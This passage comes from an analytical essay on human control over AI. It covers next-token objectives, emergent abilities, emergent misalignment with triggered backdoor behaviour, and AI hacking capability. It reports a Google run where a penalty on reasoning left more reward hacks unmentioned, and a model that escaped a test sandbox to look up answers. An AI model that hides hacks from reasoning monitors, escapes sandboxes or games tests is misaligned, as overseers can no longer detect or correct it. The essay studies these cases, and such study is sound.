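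- The goals of the parts, including those of the people involved, fit well enough with one another and with the overall goal.

These requirements help explain how people can lose control even when no machine gains it, as in the court swamped with fake evidence. Chin and colleagues give another example, research journals swamped with fake submissions. Suppose a journal receives 50 papers a week and has three editors, who can each read 20. Then people start to generate papers with AI, and 400 arrive every week. The editors can still read only 60, so they lack variety. If the fakes are as polished as the real papers, the editors can't tell them apart at a glance, so the sensing part of the loop fails too. If the publisher earns a fee for each paper it accepts, its goal now conflicts with the editors' goal. And if the journal has already dismissed the staff needed for slower checks, it can't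 easily change course.

The journal no longer reliably publishes sound work, so its editors have lost control of what they care about. Yet each AI program only wrote a paper when asked, and neither the programs nor the people who submitted the papers decide what the journal prints.

The definition is very broad. A flood of papers written by hand would have had the same effect, and Chin and colleagues accept that people could lose control in these ways long before AI. A developer also can't use the definition to determine whether a particular model is under control. Chin and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because they think people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

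That claim needs a qualification. Suppose people ask a powerful AI for whatever they want and it always obliges, although it could refuse and they couldn't make it comply. They seem to be in control because they achieve the goals they set, but a servant whose master happens to grant every request also achieves his goals. On Dennett's definition, these people don't control the AI. Chin and colleagues could answer that nobody *reliably* achieves a goal that depends on someone else's goodwill. That is a good answer, but it implies that people need either some power over the AI or a way to do without its help.

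### Control by the owners

Hipólito and Podosky (2025), in *Beyond control*, think it is misleading to describe machines as out of control. They classify views of AI by whether people can control it and whether it is neutral or carries social values. Their own view, which they call critical theory, is that people can control AI and that it carries social values. They accept that AI may raise legitimate existential concerns, but trace these to the people and organisations that control it, whose motives may not match the public interest. They therefore think that describing AI as uncontrollable distracts from the question of how to govern it.

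Their view fits many cases. Suppose a company sets a video app to maximise viewing time, measures the result every day and could change the setting within hours. Parents whose son watches the app until two in the morning may say it is out of control, but the company controls it even though the parents don't. Calling it "out of control" benefits the company by making a business decision look like something nobody chose.

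A company can own a system and still be unable to steer it, as OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra, the model it shelved. Nyholm's *A new control problem?* (2022) lists several aspects of control, including whether something follows one's values or instructions, whether one understands it and can monitor it, how precisely and how often one can intervene, and whether one can change or stop it. Different people can have different aspects of control, and perhaps nobody has all of them. An AI company can usually stop its model but understands it poorly. Hipólito and Podosky are right that even this partial control gives the company far more power than its users or the public have.

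### When control is unwelcome

Nyholm's main argument is that control over AI is not always good. He takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a highway tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that obeys every order at once will brake in the middle of traffic and may cause a crash, so more direct control would make the passenger less safe.

According to Nyholm, control can also be good or bad in itself, depending on who controls what. Many philosophers have valued self-control as a virtue and not only for its results. If an AI system is an extension of its user's own agency, controlling it may be a form of self-control. A hospital or police force would then deserve some credit for controlling its AI systems, and failing to control them would be a lapse in self-control.

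Complete control over another adult is wrong, and slavery is the extreme case. Nyholm doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, but he thinks that a robot built to look and act like a person can represent one. Full control over such a robot would symbolise something wrong, while giving up control might be unsafe. He suggests avoiding humanlike robots unless there is a very strong reason to build them. Elon Musk's 2021 plans for the Tesla Bot were for a humanoid robot weak enough to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Nyholm thinks it did not need a human form.

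The argument from symbolism is not very strong on its own. An actor who plays a slave owner also represents control over a person, and few people think the performance is wrong for that reason. Control over real people isn't always wrong either. Nyholm makes an exception for children, and employers and teachers have considerable authority within limits. His argument would be much stronger for a machine that had feelings or interests, because control would then harm the machine itself and not only what it stands for.

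Reducing one person's control over a machine can increase another's. If an automated car does not stop in highway traffic when its passenger tells it to, the passenger has lost some control over it, but the people who made the traffic rules have not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would probably call this good tracking, since they think an automated car should follow society's traffic rules rather than an individual driver's private reading of them.

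## Whether meeting a next-token objective amounts to control

Traffic rules specify what an automated car should do in at least some situations. The pretraining objective of a language model contains no such instructions and only measures the average error in predicting the next token. If a model predicts text as well as its developers hoped, it may seem odd to say that they don't control it.

### The formula

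Before each token in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. For a text of N tokens, the objective is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that actually comes at position t, p is the probability the model gave it based on the earlier tokens, and Σ sums over all N positions. Researchers call L the *loss* and measure it in nats when the logarithms are natural. A token adds nothing to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 1, and it adds more the lower its probability was.

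Suppose a text begins "The kettle is" and continues with the tokens "on", "the" and "stove". A model gives them probabilities of 0.25, 0.8 and 0.5. The negative natural logarithms of these are 1.386, 0.223 and 0.693, which average about 0.768 nats. If training raises the probability of "on" from 0.25 to 0.5, the average falls to about 0.536.

The loss can't fall to zero on ordinary text, because nobody can fully predict what people write. If half of all writers continue "The kettle is" with "on" and the other half with "boiling", a model does best by giving each a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.693 nats. A model that gives one of them 0.9 and the other 0.1 has a higher average loss of 1.204 nats. The model with the lowest loss is therefore one that reproduces the frequencies in its training text, whether or not the developers like what is frequent there.

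### An argument for control

The case for saying that such a model is under control has four premises:

1. The developers chose the objective.
2. Training made the model meet it.
3. A model that meets its objective does what its developers designed it to do.
4. A system that does what its developers designed it to do is under control.

The argument is stronger than it looks. Developers can check whether training worked by measuring the loss on text that they kept out of the training data. The objective also seems to cover all of a language model's output, because that output is only text, and the software picks each token using the same probabilities that the objective scores. The specification for the pump with the hidden vibration, by contrast, left out a part of the pump.

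*Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous AI researcher janus, offers another point in its favour. During pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect what it sees next, because people have already written all the text. The model doesn't get a better score by changing the world, so pretraining gives it no direct incentive to influence its surroundings. This differs from the case Wiener feared, in which a machine that learned to win a war game might find an unwelcome way to win.

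### Which objective, and how well the model meets it

The first premise is out of date for most models people use, because developers also train them on preferences and graded tasks. This may not matter much. Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes an exchange in which the journalist Kelsey Piper made this point and her readers replied that the later training only adds layers to a machine that basically runs on next-token prediction.

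The layers change more than that reply suggests. A pretrained model gives an insult roughly the probability that insults have in similar conversations online. Preference training makes the insult much less likely, which makes the model worse at predicting online conversations, and the developers want this. They can hardly cite its success at prediction as proof that they control it. They could instead cite the whole list of objectives, since they chose those too. This version of the argument still works, but it is harder to say what "meeting" the objectives means when improving performance on one can worsen performance on another.

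No model fully meets even the first objective, either. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on a large body of text, so developers know that the loss has fallen and how it compares with that of other models, but not how much avoidable error remains. This alone isn't a fair reason to reject the second premise, because engineering specifications have tolerances too.

A more serious problem is that developers often measure the loss on text unlike what the model processes in use. They can test a model on text outside its training data, but that text usually comes from the same kinds of sources. In use, the model continues conversations with strangers, and much of the text it continues is its own. One odd sentence early in a long answer can put the model in a context that no person would have written, and the loss on human text gives little information about what it will do from there.

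### Different models with the same loss

Saying that a model "meets the objective" describes very little of what it does, because the objective is an average over billions of tokens. The third premise uses the phrase as if it described the model's behavior.

Suppose two models are identical except on one token in a million. On those tokens, the first model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6%, and the second gives it 89%. A user who depends on those answers would find the first model useless and the second good. The second model's loss on those tokens is about 5 nats lower, but this lowers its average loss by only 0.000005 nats, for example from 2 to 1.999995. The first model could match that average by giving every other token a probability 0.0005% higher.

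A next-token objective gives every token the same weight. The word "not" in instructions for a rarely prescribed drug counts as much as a comma, and so does a token in the last step of a certain kind of proof. Tokens that are rare in the training data can also be common in use, since a pharmacist might ask about that drug all day.

The same arithmetic applies to a nearly perfect model. The gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss is the average, over all the contexts in the text, of the extra loss from not giving the best probabilities. If the gap is 0.01 nats, the model may be very slightly wrong everywhere, or it may be wrong by 5 nats on 0.2% of the tokens (two billion in every trillion) and perfect on the rest.

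There is a good mathematical argument for the third premise, but it covers only contexts that occur in the text. For each of these, only the true frequencies give the lowest average loss. Two models that both reached the minimum would therefore agree in all of these contexts, and their freedom to differ there would vanish as training improved. But most long conversations have never occurred before, and a context that never occurs in the text adds nothing to the average, so even a perfect score leaves the model's behaviour there open.

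Low loss also doesn't determine how a model arrives at its predictions. Alexander describes research at Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that Claude represents quantities such as the position in the line as points along curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody at Anthropic specified this method, and another model could presumably predict line breaks just as well in another way. The two methods might agree on ordinary pages but disagree on an unusual one.

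Alexander defends AI systems against the charge that they are "just" next-token predictors. He compares the charge to calling people survival-and-reproduction machines because evolution selected their ancestors for those things. One of his examples is a monk who vows celibacy with a brain that evolution shaped for having children. The comparison works equally well against the argument that meeting a next-token objective amounts to control. If selection for reproduction can produce monks, knowing what a process selected for is not enough to predict what its products will do in new circumstances.

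The models that developers train may differ much less than these examples allow. Large networks trained in similar ways on similar text tend to behave similarly, probably because training reaches some solutions far more easily than others. This is somewhat reassuring, but it means that a model's behaviour in unfamiliar contexts depends on the training procedure as well as the objective, and nobody yet understands the procedure well enough to predict which solutions it will tend to produce.

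Training on graded tasks raises the same problem. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* includes remarks by a researcher who studied the reasoning of OpenAI's model o3 after such training. The researcher thinks the right conclusion is "we can't tell what it is", though many people who saw the reasoning concluded that the model simply sought a high score on its current task. A model might seek a high score for its own sake, or as a means to something else, such as getting through training with another goal intact. The second possibility is much more worrying, and the researcher says that nobody can currently distinguish the two in a real model. These are personal opinions about one model, but people could read what it wrote while it worked, which gave them more information than the loss does.

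### Simulators and predictors

Researchers who agree about the objective still disagree about what kind of system it produces. In *Simulators*, janus argues that a model trained on next-token prediction is more like a law of physics for text than an agent with its own goal or a tool for one task. The laws of physics govern both people and rocks without sharing the people's aims, and a predictive model can likewise continue a story about anyone without sharing that character's aims. janus calls such a model a *simulator* and the characters in its text *simulacra*.

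This leads janus to the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which says that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents that pursue any goal, at any level of skill up to the model's own limit. With the same weights and the same loss, the model will plan a route past customs officers when given the opening of a story about a smuggler, and will plan how to catch the smuggler when the story is about a customs officer.

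If janus is right, the earlier point about incentives is less reassuring, because even if a pretrained model has no incentive to influence the world, it can produce the words and plans of a character who does. The developers' objective doesn't determine which character appears. That depends largely on the text the model is given, which may come from the developers, a customer, or a stranger whose web page the model reads.

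Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting a text can take far more intelligence than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them to get 8,633, but a model that sees 8,633 first has to factor it to predict what comes next. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them is still easy, while factoring the product is practically impossible. Similarly, researchers writing a results section can copy down what happened in their experiment, while a model has to work it out from the description of the method. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

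Readers of the post disputed several of these steps. One objected that Yudkowsky had shown only that the training task is prediction, not that the trained model is a predictor. That objection is fair, and Alexander makes the same point when he calls prediction an AI's job and not its species. Another reader argued that the tasks people do aren't capped at human ability either, because a smarter person would do them better too. Neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's narrower claim that the loss keeps falling as a model gets better at prediction, even after it has surpassed the people who wrote the text.

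A comment on the post suggests that the two sides partly misunderstand each other because people use "GPT" to mean both the network and the larger system that generates text with it, and only the larger system is a simulator. The network is a predictor because it only gives probabilities for the next token. To write a story, other software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, thousands of times. Pretraining scores the network's predictions one token at a time, while users interact with the whole system.

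Neither side in this debate gives much support to the third premise. If janus is right, a model can meet its objective while producing characters with any aims. If Yudkowsky is right, meeting the objective better can require abilities that the writers of the text didn't have. In both cases the developers chose a number for training to lower, but didn't choose the aims or abilities that resulted. How far developers can anticipate such abilities is a separate question that requires evidence about particular models.

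### Two meanings of "designed"

The fourth premise is false of engineered systems such as the pump, which met its specification while the hidden vibration grew. A defender might answer that a language model has no such hidden part, but even without one, a model that predicted perfectly could still do what nobody wants.

Suppose one in every 1,000 replies on the forums in the training data is abusive, and nothing in the earlier messages indicates which ones will be. A model that has reached the lowest possible loss on this text will also produce abuse about once in 1,000 replies. If it writes a million replies a day, about 1,000 of them will be abusive, even though the model is meeting its objective perfectly. More training on the same objective won't help, because a model that was politer than the forums would have a higher loss. Shewhart would have called this process controlled, since the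 daily number of abusive replies is predictable within limits, but the developers would want to change it at once.

The four premises seem to show that the system is under control only because "designed to do" changes meaning between the third and the fourth. In the third it refers to the objective, but in the fourth it has to refer to what the developers intended, because only then is it plausible that a system that does what it was designed to do is under control. If the phrase refers to the objective in both premises, the forum model is a counterexample to the fourth. If it refers to the developers' intention in both, the forum model is a counterexample to the third, because no developer intended the abuse.

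Reading it as intention wouldn't make the fourth premise completely true either, because the honest agent with free use of $2 million did what its company intended without being controlled.

The defender can fall back on the narrower, true claim that developers control the loss. They choose which text to measure it on, can lower it by training longer or building a larger model, and can check the result. By the standards of control engineering, this is a good example of control over one quantity. The mistake is to treat the loss as a stand-in for everything else the model does.

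### A penalty on written reasoning at Google

In October 2026 Google described a case in which a model responded to a training signal and the developers could no longer see what they cared about. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces for itself before it answers.

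A *reward hack* is a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might just store the answers to the test cases. Reading a model's reasoning is one of the best ways to catch this, because models often write down what they are about to do. If developers discourage hacking with a penalty that also applies to the reasoning, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer hacking or by no longer writing about it.

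The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They are easy to misread, because they measure different things:

| What Google measured | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| How often words related to hacking appeared | Down 61% relative to the start |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | Up 26% relative to the start |
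| Share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

So the 61% fall was only in how much the reasoning talked about hacking. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the problem was more than half solved, even though the solutions looked more like hacks than before.

We can roughly combine the last two rows if we assume that the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 were silent and 89 were open. At the end there would be 126, of which about 46 were silent and 80 open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth, much less than the 61% fall in hacking-related words. The model may still have mentioned many of its hacks but written less about each, though the published figures aren't enough to tell.

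Google also looked at a comparable run after hiding the model's thoughts. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the pressure caused the 26% rise in hacking, because training on graded tasks can encourage hacks with or without such a penalty. The run was also small, and no part of it went into a product.

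With those limits, the case closely fits the distinction between conformance and control. The model was penalised for writing about hacks, and it wrote about them less, as the training signal favoured. But the developers cared about whether the model hacked and whether they could tell. Hacking did not decrease, and may have increased. It certainly became harder to detect, because more than a third of the hacks now left no trace in the reasoning. In Kalman's terms, the penalty had made part of the system less observable.

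Nobody chose this penalty. It came from a mistake in setting up the training run, which is an ordinary malfunction, so a defender of the four premises could say that the first premise was false and the case proves little. But a developer who had chosen the penalty on purpose, hoping to discourage hacking, would have sent the model the same signal. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

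### How much influence the objective gives

Developers still have meaningful control through the training objective and the choice of data, and few people who direct anything as complicated have tools as powerful. Before pretraining, a model outputs random tokens. Afterwards it can write a letter or translate a poem, because lowering the loss required it to learn how such texts work. Developers can also steer what the model learns by adding medical papers to the training data or removing instructions for making weapons.

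The influence is indirect, though. Suppose a developer doubles the share of medical text in the training data, and the loss on medical papers falls from 2.10 to 2.05 nats. The model has evidently learned something about medicine, but the developer can't tell from the loss whether the model will warn a user who describes an overdose. That has to be tested directly. If the model gives a warning for every one of 3,000 varied descriptions, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 0.1%. This result applies only to descriptions like the ones in the test, and a new version of the model would need a new test.

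Developers often don't know which part of training produced a given behaviour either. In a short report, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind describe taking a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and training it on Gemini's usual mixture of example responses, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Most of the safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which includes the training on graded tasks. The researchers hadn't expected this, even though their own company built the model. They warn that the result may not hold for other companies' models or future versions of Gemini.

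Such measurements also depend on someone having thought of the test. Vincent Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any of the models current in October 2026. That matters to anyone who relies on the reasoning to catch a model misbehaving. Outsiders did not know about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

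## Unanticipated capabilities: whether control requires prediction

Gemini 3.1 Pro's control over its written reasoning surprised outsiders, but a model can also surprise its own developer. Matthias assumed in his argument about responsibility that control requires prediction, which would mean that every such surprise shows the developer wasn't in control. But engineers routinely control things they can't predict, so whether a surprise shows a lack of control depends on what kind of surprise it is and what people can still do about it.

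### Three meanings of "emergent"

AI researchers often call a surprising ability *emergent*. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger models have and smaller models lack. In their examples, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply. They wrote that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

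An ability can be new, abrupt or unpredicted without being all three. Water freezes abruptly at 0°C, but people can predict it. A child's reading may improve a little every week and still surprise a relative who visits once a year. Whether people predicted the ability matters most for control. Abruptness also matters, because it leaves them less time to react.

One example from 2022, involving models that are now obsolete, uses the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or its next-token objective might be the cause. Google then trained PaLM, a model of the same general kind, and at 540 billion parameters it did better than guessing. GPT-3's developers had misjudged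 both what the ability would require and when it would arrive.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness often comes from how researchers score the test. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰.

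| Accuracy per step | Average number of steps right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 92% | 46 | 1.5% |
| 94% | 47 | 4.5% |
| 96% | 48 | 13.0% |
| 98% | 49 | 36.4% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 60.5% |

Accuracy per step rises steadily in this table, but someone who looks only at completed tasks sees almost no successes and then a sharp increase. At 90% accuracy, a tester who tries 100 such tasks has about a 60% chance of seeing no successes, and might well conclude that the model lacks the ability.

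Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic. Performance jumped as models grew when only a completely correct answer earned credit, but improved gradually when answers were scored by how close their digits were to the correct sequence. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quotes Schaeffer as saying there is no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts".

Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance. They did not think this settled the question, because they couldn't use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise. Scores also jumped on some tasks where the model only had to choose between given answers, so the need to produce a multi-step answer could not explain those jumps.

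Later work supports them on that point. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues used two large sets of multiple-choice questions to test models at many stages of training. They scored the models by accuracy and by two continuous measures, including the probability a model gave to the correct answer. All three measures began to improve only after the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. They therefore proposed calling an ability emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it.

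Chance can also decide whether progress looks smooth. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers trained small models many times on addition, changing only the random numbers that set each model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then tested the models on longer numbers than those used in training. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, one good and one poor. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a steady trend or a sudden breakthrough, depending on which cluster each model landed in.

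The 2023 reply explains many jumps in capability, though not all, and the jumps it explains can still be harmful. A program for breaking into a computer either gets in or fails, and knowing that its accuracy per step rose smoothly doesn't help the computer's owner. The reply is more useful to a developer who can measure accuracy per step and knows roughly how many steps a dangerous task takes. If accuracy per step were 94%, the developer could see that a few more percentage points would make the whole task feasible.

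### What developers can forecast

Developers can forecast training loss well, and Wei and colleagues noted that its relation to scale holds over more than seven orders of magnitude. Performance on particular skills is much harder to forecast. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that related scores to pretraining loss. On only 18 (39%) did scores improve smoothly enough for a developer to extrapolate from small models to larger ones. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, went up and down, jumped, varied too much to show a clear pattern or followed no trend.

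The trends also depended on details of the experiment. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, scores rose and fell in one research group's data but followed a clean curve in another's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other things. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% figure doesn't mean that the other 61% of abilities will surprise developers. Some of the irregular tasks were just noisy, and Lourie and colleagues relied on data from two existing projects. They also expect that better methods may solve some of the problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging results, in which accuracy often followed a simple curve when researchers kept conditions fixed. But it also notes that models trained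 with similar amounts of computation can differ greatly, because later training draws out abilities that pretraining left unused. The paper itself estimates the highest scores that models can reach with a given amount of pretraining. This is more useful for safety than an average, because a developer needs to prepare for what the model might be able to do after someone trains it further.

Forecasts work better for many skills taken together, because surprises in different directions partly cancel out. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best score had risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. But in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, above both the previous record of 169 and the earlier trend.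 A line rising 14 points a year from the 136.6 of OpenAI's o1-mini, the earliest model in the series, would have reached about 167 by then, which puts Fable 5.2 roughly half a year ahead of the trend.

A company that knew a model's score on Epoch's index in advance would still not know which jobs the model could do. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch tried six models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

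Forecasts of hacking ability have done badly. According to *AI Radar #31*, a newsletter that summarises another Epoch analysis, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of past trends in developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a security flaw. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, recalls that every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on the company's CyScenarioBench test at the end of 2025. The leading closed models later began to score above 0%. The earlier scores showed no trend, so nobody could have extrapolated from them to the date of the first success.

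### Emergent misalignment

A model's behavior can change unexpectedly, as well as its abilities. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. Some of the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then contained dangerous advice or the claim that AI should enslave humanity. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The effect also appeared, more weakly, in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. A later version of the paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported rates of up to 50% in some models.

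Two comparisons helped narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did a model trained on the same flawed code when the users in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the examples was harming an unsuspecting user.

The model met its new training objective by learning to write insecure code, but the training also changed its behaviour far outside programming. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues asked other researchers to rate a list of possible results, and the researchers found the real ones highly surprising. The rates come from selected questions, so they don't show the share of bad answers in ordinary use. The training made GPT-4o answer more readily as a villain, but it probably didn't give the model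 a new ability, because the original model could already write a villain's speech.

Later studies offer a similar explanation. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after such training and found a pattern associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models learn a general tendency to do harm more easily than a narrow one. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Both results fit janus's idea that a language model can play many characters and that further training may change which one it plays.

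Wang and colleagues also found that a few hundred examples of harmless behaviour were enough to undo most of the damage. So developers who completely failed to predict such a model's behaviour could still have corrected it with little further training, provided they noticed the problem, which they might not. In one of the original experiments, the model learned to write insecure code only when a request contained a certain trigger, and its misaligned answers on other subjects also appeared only with the trigger. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

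### Prediction and correction

Shewhart's example of an eclipse, which people can predict but not change, shows that prediction is not sufficient for control in the sense of steering. A thermostat that keeps a house warm through an unforecast cold spell shows that prediction is not always necessary either. Control doesn't require a forecast of what will go wrong, but it does require knowing roughly what the corrections will do. Matthias's premise is therefore too strong as it stands.

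An unanticipated change does mean a loss of control if nobody detects it, if the available corrections are too weak, or if the harm comes before they take effect. A gas heater with a blocked flue illustrates all three. The thermostat measures only temperature, so it holds the room at 20°C while carbon monoxide builds up. An alarm would detect the gas, but it is little help if the heater has no off switch and the windows and door won't open. Even if people in the room could open a window, the alarm won't help if it sounds after they have all passed out.

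People in a room with a blocked heater flue don't need to have predicted the blockage. They need an alarm that detects the gas early and a way to stop the heater or get out. An AI developer likewise needs tests that reveal a new ability, changes that reduce it or restrict its use, and enough time to make them. Ashby's law of requisite variety applies here too, because a developer who can only retrain the model may have no effective response to an ability that retraining barely affects.

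A thermostat can control a room's temperature without predicting the weather, because cold weather doesn't make its thermometer less accurate. Developers can likewise use feedback to cope with an unpredicted improvement in a skill such as translation. Feedback works much less well when the new skill weakens that feedback. A model that gets better at recognising tests, or at keeping its plans out of its written reasoning, makes the developer's measurements less reliable.

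Prediction matters more when correction is slow or impossible, so the ICRC's demand for predictable effects makes sense for a weapon that nobody can call back but would be excessive for a heater. Forecasts can also give people time to prepare corrections. Suppose a software company expects AI models to reach a certain level of hacking ability in twelve months and plans to spend ten months repairing its products. If the models arrive seven months early, as Mythos Preview did relative to past trends, the company has only five months for repairs and will be exposed even though it predicted the ability correctly.

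### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained version of its Kimi K3 model. The company planned to publish the weights, so that anyone could download and run the model. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* credits the model's improvements to much more reinforcement learning and describes the returns from it as "stable, predictable".

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises Moonshot's account of how the model became better at hacking as its other abilities improved. Its ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily during training, which the company attributed to security-related material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier writes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is a little generous, since anyone who includes security tasks in training can expect some improvement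 at security, and attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. By Moonshot's account, the skill was a gradual side effect of pursuing something else.

Moonshot removed the security-related material from both stages of training and kept the general programming tasks. It then measured the difference on an in-house test that uses recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. To pass, it has to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, and it has three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

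| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

The further training raised the score by 57.2 points with the security material included. Without that material, the rise was 9.5 points smaller, a reduction of about a sixth. Most of the skill evidently came from elsewhere, probably from general programming ability, because understanding a large program well enough to repair it is much of what someone needs to break it. Moonshot could hardly have removed that ability without ruining the product.

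Even the 9.5-point reduction may matter less in practice than on the test, because an attacker who runs the model privately can try as often as the budget allows. If every attempt had the same chance of success, a score of 81% in three attempts would mean about 42% per attempt, and an attacker would need only five attempts to exceed the uncut version's 90.5%. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the number of attempts needed is probably higher, and some tasks may have become impossible for the released model.

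Moonshot therefore detected the ability in time to act before publishing. Its correction was weak, but whether it was too weak depends on the target. According to Constantin, the company aimed to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's own test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7%. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro would have exceeded that score and the released version did not, so by this standard the correction was just strong enough. Someone who wanted an open model that is poor at writing exploits would say it failed by a wide margin.

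Moonshot could also have made a much stronger correction by keeping the weights to itself and offering the model only through its own servers, where it could block suspicious requests and close the accounts of people who misused the model. The company argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams that check old software which rarely gets a security review, and this is a serious reason for publishing. But publishing the weights, which Moonshot planned to do by 4 November, means giving up this control. As Constantin points out, nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so the company can't restrict what they do with their copies, however much it later learns about the model's abilities.

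### Testing before release

Arguably, developers don't need to predict abilities if they can find them by testing and correct them before release. Moonshot's experience partly supports this, as does a similar case at Z.ai, another Chinese company. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately rewarded its GLM-5.3 model for finding security flaws. The model also became better at building exploits than its designers had intended, and the company delayed publishing the weights. Both companies discovered the problem by measuring it, without needing a scaling law, and then only had to be willing to wait.

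The reply depends on the tests, though, and different hacking tests can give very different results. In July 2026, according to the same article, the US and UK government AI institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks from ExploitBench and found that it never ran arbitrary code. The most capable proprietary models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Yet NIST, the US standards agency, gives K3 a score of 32% on ExploitBench, apparently because the score counts milestones on the way to a working exploit. On Moonshot's test, where the model gets a hint, K3 produced a working exploit on a third of the tasks. The 50-step example shows why a government that relied on the count of zero would have had less warning of K3.1 Pro than one that looked at the milestones.

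K3 also showed that a model can interfere with its own test. Constantin reports that it drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test's isolated environment and looking up the answers online. This invalidated its benchmark score, although it revealed something about its hacking ability.

People can also find abilities in a model after its developer has finished testing. Wei and colleagues give the example of chain-of-thought prompting, in which users ask a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. The technique improved performance on mathematical word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters or more. A developer who tested such a model before anyone had thought of the technique would have underestimated its ability, and the model would later have scored higher with the same weights. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further, perhaps on the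 material Moonshot removed.

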